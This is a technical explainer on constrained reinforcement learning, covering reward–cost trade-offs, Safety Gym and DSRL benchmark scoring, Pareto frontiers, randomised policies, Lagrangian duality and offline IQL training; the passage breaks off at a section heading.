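# The reward-cost trade-off in constrained reinforcement learning: reckless reward seeking versus overly conservative cost avoidance

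## What is the agent asked to do, and how is it scored?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training makes behavior that led to more reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which tallies events such as collisions or speeding, and sets a limit on it. Behavior that earns more reward often also incurs more cost. If researchers train one agent only to maximize reward (a reward agent) and another only to minimize cost (a cost agent), the reward agent usually far exceeds the cost limit, while the cost agent stays within it but gets little done. The desired agent lies somewhere between the two, and exactly where depends on the problem's requirements and the benchmark's scoring rules.

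One example is CarGoal1, a simulated robot task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later rebuilt and extended. A small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third moves on a flat floor marked with a goal circle and eight hazard circles. The hazards do not physically block the car, so it can drive across them. When the car reaches the goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout.

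At every step the agent receives the state, which here consists of 72 numbers. Of these, 24 come from the car's own motion sensors and 48 from simulated lidar that detects the goal, the hazards and a vase (an obstacle that incurs no cost when hit in this version). The agent then chooses an action, two numbers between −1 and 1 that set the force on each wheel. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training an agent means adjusting its policy.

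Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for the task, *Goal*, defines the reward at each step as the car's previous distance to the goal minus its current distance, multiplied by a constant, plus a bonus for arriving. The total reward for reaching a goal therefore doesn't depend on the car's route. A detour around a hazard doesn't reduce that reward, but it takes time, so a car that takes many detours reaches fewer goals in its 1,000 steps.

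The agent receives a cost signal separate from its reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced the original Safety Gym, sets the cost at 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an episode's total cost is the number of unsafe steps. In the current Safety-Gymnasium documentation, the cost of being in a hazard instead rises towards the centre of the zone. Under either rule, a shortcut through a hazard adds cost without changing the reward. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, on CarGoal1 using only the reward. It earned a reward of 32.57 per episode at a cost of 58.91, above their limit of 25.

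### The constrained problem

The formal model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a cost function. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add up the rewards and the costs of an episode τ of T steps,

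$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t,$$

and state the problem in terms of the expected values of these totals. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average of $R(\tau)$ over the episodes that a policy π produces, and $J_C(\pi)$ for the average of $C(\tau)$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad J_C(\pi)\le\kappa .$$

The agent's task is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost is at most κ, the cost limit. Some papers multiply later rewards and costs by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1, including *Safety-Gymnasium* (in its definitions) and *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025). The benchmark scores discussed below use undiscounted sums.

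The limit applies to expected cost, which is the average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some very costly episodes. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 150 in the tenth has an expected cost of 15, which satisfies a limit of 20. Where that is unacceptable, designers can impose a stricter constraint. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a costly episode, on the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, and on the expected cost in every state. The offline benchmark uses none of these.

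The inequality also means that cost matters only in whether it exceeds the limit. With κ at 20, a policy with a cost of 19 and slightly more reward beats a policy with zero cost. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. They rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it, regardless of reward. A reward agent therefore ignores the condition that determines whether its reward counts, while a cost agent keeps reducing cost well below the limit, where further reductions don't improve its ranking.

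Safety Gym supplies the cost at each step, but the human designer chooses the threshold κ, so the same driving can count as safe in one paper and unsafe in another.

### Why a limit and not a fine

A designer could instead subtract a fine from the reward for every unit of cost and let an ordinary algorithm maximise the difference. To show the problem with this, OpenAI's announcement of Safety Gym gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and the trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it, so nobody has to guess the fine in advance. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a similar example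 in which an agent with a penalty of −100 per collision may still choose to collide if it expects to make up more than that elsewhere.

Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot work out the right penalty for unsafe behavior before training. No formula turns a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" into a weight on cost, because the right weight depends on how much reward the agent can gain by being unsafe, and that only becomes clear as it learns.

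A small change in the fine for each unit of cost can turn a reckless agent into an overly conservative one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compares a constrained algorithm of the same name with fixed fines of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. On Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward by running in a circle while staying within bounds. A fine of 1 produced policies that maximised reward but incurred very high costs, while a fine of 5 produced policies that kept cost down but never learned to earn any reward. Any compromise therefore lay between 1 and 5. This evidence comes from one task, in a paper that promotes an alternative to fixed fines. Ray and colleagues later found that the alternative performed poorly on Safety Gym, but that doesn't show that fixed fines work well.

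A penalty that works on one task also does not carry over to another. In the experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), robots that could earn more reward needed a larger penalty before they met the constraint. According to the paper, reward is also low early in training and rises later, so a penalty that is about right for a skilled agent can outweigh all the reward an untrained one earns. The untrained agent then learns to satisfy the constraint but ignores the task, and it may never stop doing so.

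One refinement is to penalize only the excess over the limit, so that cost below κ incurs no penalty. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a constrained algorithm, explains why this does not fully solve the problem. If the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, it generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Squaring a tiny excess makes it even smaller, so a slight violation adds almost no penalty but still brings extra reward. Certain penalties with a kink at the limit can be exact at a finite coefficient, under further conditions. In practice, according to the paper, designers often need large or task-specific coefficients, which make training noisier and can leave the agent overly conservative.

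The same difficulty arises outside robotics. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) studies agents that must finish a job within a spending budget. It notes that a cost penalty sets a single trade-off between success and spending but doesn't directly control how often the agent overspends, so it separately constrains the probability of overspending at each budget.

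One objection to constraints is that they only move the difficulty to writing the cost function, and a bad cost function will produce an unsafe agent that meets its limit. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach cost functions by example, just as they teach rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human will transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling one particular widget. This is a fair argument for keeping reward and cost separate, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost function measures the right thing. On the benchmarks, the cost function is correct by definition, so the only difficulty is finding a policy that keeps cost within the limit.

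### Two forecasts for every action

To choose well at one step, an agent needs some idea of what follows. A Q-function supplies it: an estimate of the total still to come if the agent takes a certain action now and then follows a given policy. A constrained problem calls for two of them. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one for reward and one for cost, which amount to

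$$Q^{r}_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big], \qquad Q^{c}_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k \,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

Suppose the car in CarGoal1 faces a hazard, and the goal is just beyond the hazard. Driving straight on tends to have a high reward value and a high cost value. Steering around the hazard has a lower reward value, because it takes longer, and a lower cost value. A reward agent picks the action with the highest reward value regardless of cost, while a cost agent picks the action with the lowest cost value regardless of reward.

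An agent that must respect κ has to compare its cost forecast with a fixed limit, so a small error can change which actions it allows. Suppose the car has already accumulated a cost of 12 under a limit of 20, and an action has a true cost value of 6. The expected total is 18, so the action is acceptable. If the estimate is 3 too high, the total becomes 21 and the agent wrongly rejects the action. Adding 3 to every reward value would not affect the agent's choice, because the same action would still rank highest. Liu and colleagues also note that small biases in a Q-function rarely do much harm in ordinary offline learning, but that under a cost threshold, estimates that are too low lead to risky policies and estimates that are too high lead to overly conservative ones.

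### Learning from a recording

Everything so far also applies to an agent that practises in the simulator. But designers often want to avoid practice, because a car on a real road can't be allowed to learn about collisions by having them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without trying any actions itself. Each record holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state.

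The fitted reward function can be wrong about actions that the recording does not contain. Suppose that in some state the recorded drivers either braked or turned left, and the function gives those actions values of 10 and 12. Nobody tried full throttle there, but the network returns a number for any input, and for full throttle it returns 20. An agent free to practise would try full throttle, find that it was worth 3, and correct the estimate. Offline training cannot make that correction, so a policy that picks the highest value picks full throttle.

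Such errors also spread, because many methods fit a Q-function partly to its own estimates. The target for an action is the reward on this step plus the estimated value of the policy's next action. If that next action is the untested full throttle, the inflated 20 goes into the target for the step before, and then into the one before that. The same can happen with the cost function, where an agent that seeks low cost can be misled by an untested action whose estimate is too low.

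Such a move is usually called an out-of-distribution action, meaning one unlike those in the dataset, and the resulting mistake in its estimated value is called extrapolation error. Chemingui and colleagues call the mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the learned policy the key challenge of offline learning. Most methods address it with some form of pessimism, such as penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. This keeps the policy where the value estimates are reliable, but it also ties the policy to the way the recorded agents behaved.

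Offline agents have a second handicap that is specific to constrained problems. An offline agent can only estimate whether its policy's average cost is below κ, because it can't run the policy for a hundred episodes and measure the cost as an online agent can.

### The benchmark and its scores

The standard test for offline agents of this kind is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It has 38 tasks from three simulators.

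| Suite | Tasks | Recorded episodes | Steps per episode | Usual cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 500 or 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | about 15,000 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

The Safety-Gymnasium tasks include 16 navigation problems, one of which is CarGoal1, and five problems in which a simulated body such as a cheetah or a hopper earns reward for speed but incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) offers 16 environments built on a free physics engine. DSRL uses eight of them, with one running task and one circling task each for a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with traffic, in which the agent incurs cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

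How strict a cost limit is depends on the task. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps allows 1 in 50 steps to be unsafe, while a limit of 10 on BallRun, whose episodes last 100 steps, allows 1 in 10. On CarRun, the top limit of 40 excludes none of the recorded episodes, because the highest cost among them is 40.

For the first two suites, Liu and colleagues trained a range of constrained algorithms in the simulators, varying the cost limit during training, and recorded the agents' behaviour. They kept the policies fairly random to make the behaviour more varied. Then they pooled the recordings and thinned out episodes with nearly the same total reward and total cost. On MetaDrive, they instead varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. The datasets mix many policies, from careful to reckless, and the proportions chosen by the benchmark's designers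 affect what an offline agent can learn. For CarGoal1, the pool contains 1,671 episodes, with a maximum episode cost of 120.

Only the learning is offline. To score a finished policy, researchers put it back into the simulator and let it drive. Raw totals differ wildly between tasks, so DSRL rescales them. For a policy with average reward $R_\pi$ and average cost $C_\pi$,

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon}.$$

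Liu and colleagues multiply the first formula by 100 in their text but leave the factor out of their tables, as most later papers do. Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest observed total rewards for the task, and they stay fixed even when a researcher removes part of the dataset to make the task harder. A policy can earn less than $r_{\min}$ or more than $r_{\max}$, and Liu and colleagues report average scores as low as −1.01 and as high as 1.05. Because $r_{\max}$ doesn't depend on the cost limit κ, a policy that does as well as κ permits can still score far below 1 if the best observed episode was reckless.

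Normalised cost is cost divided by the limit, with the small number ε preventing division by zero when the limit is zero. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe. With the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used, PPO's cost of 58.91 on CarGoal1 gives a normalised cost of about 2.4.

Liu and colleagues test each algorithm in DSRL at three cost limits, with three random seeds and 20 episodes each, then average the results into one reward and one cost per task. They wanted to reward methods that cope with different limits, which is reasonable, but the average can hide a violation. Suppose a policy on a MetaDrive task has a cost of 15 whatever the limit. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The table would list this policy as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

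In general, a constant cost C averages out at

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}\right)\approx 0.058\,C,$$

which stays at or below 1 for any C up to about 17.1. For the Safety-Gymnasium limits of 20, 40 and 80 the figure doubles to about 34.3. The rule can also err on the harsh side. A constant cost of 19 respects two of the three limits in the lower set, yet it averages 1.11 and counts as unsafe.

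Reward agents and cost agents have a constant cost, since neither sees κ during training and each behaves the same at every limit. Methods that adapt to the limit can also benefit from the averaging. Chemingui and colleagues report that their main method, which switches between a reward agent and a cost agent, is safe on 34 of the 38 tasks by the averaged score. At individual settings, it was safe on 33 tasks at the middle limits and 28 at the strictest usual limits. At half the strictest usual limits (10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites), it was safe on 18.

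## Why does optimising a single objective lead to an extreme?

Even an agent that had learned perfectly, and so knew the exact expected reward and cost of every policy available to it, would go to an extreme if it optimised only reward or only cost.

Suppose a car makes one trip per episode and chooses among four routes. Each route has a fixed reward and cost, and the numbers are made up.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
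|---|---|---|
| Fast (straight through the hazards) | 10 | 8 |
| Detour (around most of them) | 8 | 2 |
| Slow (around all of them) | 3 | 0 |
| Waiting (the car never sets off) | 0 | 0 |

The reward agent picks the fast route because it has the highest reward, 10. The detour would give up only 2 points of reward and reduce cost by 6 units, but the agent's objective doesn't include cost. The cost agent also rejects the detour, because a cost of 2 is worse than a cost of 0. Better training would not lead either agent to the detour, since each has already found the optimum of its own objective.

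The cost agent also faces a tie. The slow route and waiting both incur zero cost, so both are optimal, and the agent may finish the trip or never leave the kerb. The same happens in real tasks such as CarGoal1, where a car incurs no cost if it stands still outside the hazards, turns on the spot there, or drives carefully from goal to goal. Which of these a cost agent ends up doing depends on factors outside its objective, such as the network's starting weights. A reward agent can face a tie too. If a fifth route earned 10 and cost 20, the agent would have no reason to prefer the fast one. But ties are more likely when minimising cost, because many policies can reach zero cost, while few usually reach the highest possible reward.

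Whether an extreme is wrong depends on the limit. If κ is 8 or more, the fast route is the right choice. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best policy within the limit. A tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one. At κ = 2 the fast route is tempting. An agent that maximises reward perfectly will choose a tempting policy whenever one exists, and the designer can drop the constraint only if there are none.

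### The set of possible trade-offs

Now plot every policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. The four routes give four points. More become available if the car may toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode, following policy $\pi_1$ with probability p and policy $\pi_2$ otherwise. Its averages over many episodes are

$$J_R=p\,J_R(\pi_1)+(1-p)\,J_R(\pi_2),\qquad J_C=p\,J_C(\pi_1)+(1-p)\,J_C(\pi_2).$$

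As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line between the two policies' points. The achievable set is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points. In the example, the set is a four-sided figure with a route at each corner.

The same holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, and there are only finitely many such policies. According to *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025), any randomised policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, so randomising adds points between the deterministic ones but none outside the figure they form. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that, for discounted totals, the achievable set is a convex polytope (a flat-sided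 figure) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same for long-run averages per step, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and cost and strictly better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no policy dominates. A point inside the figure can't be on the frontier, because the point directly above it has the same cost and more reward. The frontier is therefore the upper edge of the figure, up to the point of highest reward. In the example, it runs from slow to detour to fast. Waiting is not on it, because slow earns more reward at the same cost.

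Moving from slow to detour adds 2.5 points of reward per extra unit of cost, while moving from detour to fast adds only a third of a point. The upper edge of a convex figure can become flatter as cost rises but never steeper, so the return on extra cost never increases. The reward agent sits at the far right end of the frontier, where the last units of cost added the least reward. The cost agent sits at the left end, where a little more cost would add the most reward, or directly below that end if it chooses a policy with the same minimum cost but less reward.

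It is tempting to make one good agent by tossing a coin between the two extremes. Suppose κ = 2. The fast route costs 8, so the car can take it in a quarter of episodes. If it waits in the rest, it earns

$$\tfrac14\times10+\tfrac34\times0=2.5.$$

If it takes the slow route the rest of the time, it earns $\tfrac14\times10+\tfrac34\times3=4.75$. The detour has the same expected cost and earns 8. Mixing the fast route with waiting gives a point on the bottom edge of the figure, so its reward of 2.5 is the lowest of any policy with an expected cost of 2. Choosing between two policies at random can only give points on the line between them, and the detour lies far above both lines.

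How much is lost depends on the limit. For κ between 0 and 8, the mixture of fast and slow earns 3 + 7κ/8. It falls 3.25 short of the frontier at κ = 2 and about 1.6 short at κ = 5, and it matches the frontier at κ = 0 and κ = 8. If the example had no detour, the line from slow to fast would be the frontier, and the mixture would be the best possible policy. So the harm done by mixing whole episodes depends on how far the frontier bulges above that line. (An agent that switches between the two policies within an episode can reach other points.)

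### When the best policy needs a coin toss

At κ = 5 no single route uses the whole allowance. The detour leaves 3 units of cost unspent, while the fast route overspends by 3. A car that tosses a fair coin between them has an expected cost of 5 and earns

$$\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times8=9,$$

which no single route earns within the limit. According to the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, the best policy in a problem with tempting policies always has an expected cost of exactly κ, provided that the policy may keep an extra yes-or-no variable, such as the result of a coin toss.

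*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, credits a book by Eitan Altman with the result that the optimal policy of a CMDP may need to randomise. The post gives a two-state example in which only the first step matters. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 point of reward and 1 point on a safety score that must average at least zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and score zero on both, or move right and gain 1 point of reward while losing 1 on the safety score. Suppose that three-quarters of episodes start on the left. An agent that always stays there averages a reward of 0.25. One that always moves averages a reward of 1 but breaks the constraint, with a safety score of −0.5. The best policy moves in a third of the episodes that start on the left, which brings the average safety score to exactly zero and the average reward to 0.5.

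The best policy changes with the mix of starting states. If only half of the episodes start on the left, the agent can always move. In an unconstrained problem, one policy can be best from every starting state. When the constraint applies to the average cost, a low cost from one starting state can leave room for more risk from another, so the best action in a state depends on how often the agent starts elsewhere.

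The agent doesn't need much randomness. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), citing earlier work by Feinberg and Rothblum, states that a problem with W constraints has an optimal solution that makes one random choice at the start among W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in a single state. With one cost limit, the agent chooses between two policies that differ in one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar bound for countably many states, and *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives one for trials of fixed length. An optimal mixture therefore needs only two neighbouring policies on the frontier, such as fast and detour, whereas the reward agent and the cost agent are usually far apart on it.

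A policy that depends only on the current state cannot use the result of a coin toss from the start of the episode, but it can toss the coin at the fork where the two routes part, though the odds may need adjusting. Suppose the car returns to the fork after each trip, and that a fast trip takes 10 steps and a detour 20. To spend half of its time on each kind of trip, the car must take the fast route two times in three. Luo and Pappas give the general formula for this correction, which depends on how often each policy visits the fork.

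An agent does not always need a randomised policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that deterministic policies can achieve everything randomised ones can if no single starting state and no single next state ever has positive probability. Intuitively, the agent can rely on the randomness of its surroundings instead of randomising its own choices. For example, if the car starts at a random point along a line, it can go fast from one half of the line and take the detour from the other. Robot tasks with continuous positions may meet this condition, but not in a simulator where the state and action fully determine the next state, because that next state then has probability one.

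In practice people may object to a coin toss even where it is optimal. The blog post mentions autonomous driving, where a random choice raises problems of accountability and explanation. In the example, however, banning randomness lowers the best reward at κ = 5 from 9 to 8, and in the worst case, according to the post, the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and worst policies. Banning randomness can also make the problem much harder to compute. A linear program finds the best randomised policy, but even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

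### Putting a price on cost

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of cost also combines reward and cost into a single objective. The agent maximises $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$, where the penalty λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The four routes then score as follows.

| Route | General score | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 − 8λ | **8.4** | 2 | −14 |
| Detour | 8 − 2λ | 7.6 | **6** | 2 |
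| Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast is optimal when λ is below 1/3, the detour is optimal between 1/3 and 2.5, and slow is optimal above 2.5. These thresholds are the two slopes of the frontier. The agent accepts more cost as long as each extra unit of cost adds more than λ units of reward.

The reward agent is the case λ = 0. The cost agent resembles an agent with a very large λ, except that its objective leaves out reward entirely. The combined objective still counts reward however large λ is, so slow always scores 3 points more than waiting. Training on cost alone can therefore produce a worse policy than the most cautious combined objective would.

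As λ rises past 1/3, the car's cost drops straight from 8 to 2. This may be why the Ant-Circle robots went from one extreme to the other between fines of 1 and 5, although imperfect learning could also explain it. The thresholds also depend on the units of reward. If the designer counted reward in points a hundred times smaller, the routes would earn 1,000, 800, 300 and 0, and the thresholds would rise to about 33 and 250. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even if its weight is small.

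To choose λ for a given limit, researchers use the dual problem, as in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). For each λ, define

$$d(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-\kappa)\big].$$

No policy within the limit can earn more than d(λ), because $J_C(\pi)-\kappa$ is zero or negative for such a policy, and subtracting λ times it cannot push the score below the policy's reward. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound. At κ = 5, the bound is 10 for λ = 0 and 11 for λ = 1. It is lowest at λ = 1/3, where it equals 9. The best coin toss also earns 9, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum, is zero. If the designer bans coin tosses, the lowest bound stays at 9 but the best permitted reward falls to 8, which leaves a gap of 1.

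*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for discounted problems if the agent may use any randomised policy, the rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare. Altman (1998) had an earlier duality result for problems with countably many states. The theorem isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and problems of that kind often have a gap. The proof replaces each policy with a record of how often it takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and mixing two achievable sets of frequencies always gives another achievable set. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, like the frontier above, so the gap is zero.

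The result can fail when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and must allow for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the duality gap stays above zero until that uncertainty disappears.

### The right price may not give the right policy

A zero gap means that solving the dual problem gives the optimal reward, but it does not guarantee that maximising the combined objective gives the optimal policy. At κ = 2, the detour alone scores highest for any λ strictly between 1/3 and 2.5, so the method works. At κ = 5, the right multiplier is 1/3, where the fast route, the detour and every mixture of them score about 7.33. Maximising this score does not favour the equal mixture over either pure route, so an algorithm may return the fast route,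 whose cost of 8 exceeds κ.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example. An agent moves among three places, 0, 1 and 2. It must spend at least a third of its time at 1 and at least a third at 2, and otherwise be at 0 as much as possible. From 0 it must move to 1 or 2, and from 1 or 2 it can either stay or return to 0. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

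Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at place 0, $\lambda_1$ at place 1 and $\lambda_2$ at place 2. If both weights are below 1, it returns to place 0 as quickly as possible and spends half its time there, so it can't spend a third of its time at each of the other two. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays at the place with that weight forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the objective doesn't distinguish the correct one from the rest.

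Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimum, but a constrained problem often has only randomised ones. In that case, a deterministic policy and a randomised one both maximise the combined objective at the right λ, so the maximiser isn't unique. This argument doesn't cover limits that fall on a corner of the frontier, such as κ = 2. Picking the wrong tied policy does little harm if the frontier has many closely spaced corners, because the policies on either side of κ then have nearly the same cost. In the example, the two costs are much further apart, at 2 and 8.

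The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting λ while the agent acts. In the example with κ = 5, each fast trip exceeds the limit by 3 and raises λ, while each detour is 3 below it and lowers λ. Once λ is close to 1/3, the car alternates between the two routes, with an average cost of 5 and an average reward of 9. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that in the long run this procedure meets the constraints with probability one. Its average reward is nearly optimal, and gets closer to the optimum as the adjustments to λ get smaller. Their conditions include bounded rewards and a policy that meets every constraint with room to spare. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of trips, so it no longer holds if a designer stops the procedure and keeps the current policy. The car would then take the same route on every trip, either the fast one or the detour.

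Averaging all the policies from the sequence would also work, but the designer would have to store them all or find one network that reproduces their average, and there may be no such network. Paternain and colleagues prove that restricting the agent to a family of networks creates only a small gap if the family can closely imitate every randomised policy. If its action probabilities are off by at most ε in any state, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 the error is multiplied by 100. They tested this on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer path crosses a safe one. The agent learned to take the safe bridge when its policy divided the grid finely enough, but it failed to learn a successful policy when it treated each large block of the grid as a single state.

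They also admit that commonly used networks generally don't meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. The resulting distribution usually has a single peak, so the policy can steer roughly straight on or roughly to the left, but it can't do each half of the time without often choosing a direction in between.

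## Why does an agent trained offline on reward alone become reckless?

An agent that maximizes reward perfectly drives through hazards when that earns more reward. An agent that learns from recorded data can also drive through them for no gain, because its estimates of reward are wrong.

An agent trained offline on reward alone neither avoids cost nor seeks it. Cost appears nowhere in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so changing every recorded cost in the dataset would produce the same agent. A hazard affects what the agent learns only if it affects reward. For example, if the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, falls, the episode ends and it earns nothing more, so a reward agent learns to stay upright. In DSRL's version of the task, running faster earns more reward even above the speed limit, so the same agent learns to exceed the limit. An agent that ignores cost can still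 incur little of it. On CarPush1, where a car pushes a box to a goal, one reward agent trained by Chemingui and colleagues had zero cost, but it also earned almost no reward.

### IQL: copying the better recorded actions

Chemingui and colleagues trained their agents with two offline algorithms. One is implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, which never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. IQL fits a Q-function, a value function V(s) and a policy. V(s) summarizes how good the recorded actions in state s are.

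IQL fits V by expectile regression. For each recorded state and action, let $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Training minimises the average of

$$L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau\,u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.7, setting V too low counts for more than setting it too high, so V moves towards the values of the better actions. In the earlier example, if half the recorded drivers braked (worth 10) and half turned left (worth 12), V is 10 + 2τ, which gives 11 at τ = 0.5 and 11.4 at τ = 0.7. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 12, the value of the best recorded action. The mistaken value of 20 for full throttle does not affect V, because no recorded driver tried it.

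The algorithm then fits Q(s,a) to the recorded reward plus the discounted value V of the next recorded state. This target doesn't depend on the policy's next action, so inflated estimates of untested actions can't spread through it.

Finally, IQL trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, but with unequal weights. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}\big[\exp(\beta A(s,a))\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

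where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and A is the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than V. Chemingui and colleagues set β to 3. In the example with τ = 0.7, braking has an advantage of −1.4 and a weight of about 0.015, while turning left has an advantage of 0.6 and a weight of about 6. Each recorded left turn therefore counts about 400 times as much as each recorded braking.

That preference depends on the units of reward. If the two actions were worth 0.10 and 0.12, the ratio of their weights would be only 1.06, and the agent would choose each action almost as often as the drivers did. IQL is close to plain imitation when differences in value are small.

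Chemingui and colleagues set τ to 0.5 in MetaDrive and 0.7 in the other two suites. In the example, the ratio is 400 at either setting, because IQL subtracts the same V from both actions, but τ does change how Q values what follows an action. At 0.5, Q estimates the reward an action leads to if a typical recorded driver then takes over, even though the reward agent can pick a better action than that driver now. At 0.7, the estimate is based on a driver who is somewhat better at earning reward. Suppose that changing lanes earns more reward only if the driver then overtakes, and that only a few recorded drivers did. Q would value the lane change more at 0.7 than at 0.5. The lower setting should therefore keep the MetaDrive agents closer to average recorded driving, but it doesn't make them careful, because the calculation still leaves out cost.

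The researchers train a cost agent the same way, fitting a second Q-function and value function to the recorded costs. They then use the negative of the cost advantage, so the weight becomes $\exp(-\beta A^c)$ and the agent copies lower-cost actions most strongly. Their paper doesn't specify which way the expectile leans for cost. If it mirrored the reward agent exactly, it would lean towards the lower-cost recorded actions, but applying τ = 0.7 directly to cost would make it lean towards the higher-cost ones. This makes no difference in MetaDrive, where τ = 0.5 and the expectile is the average.

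### SAC+BC: proposing new actions

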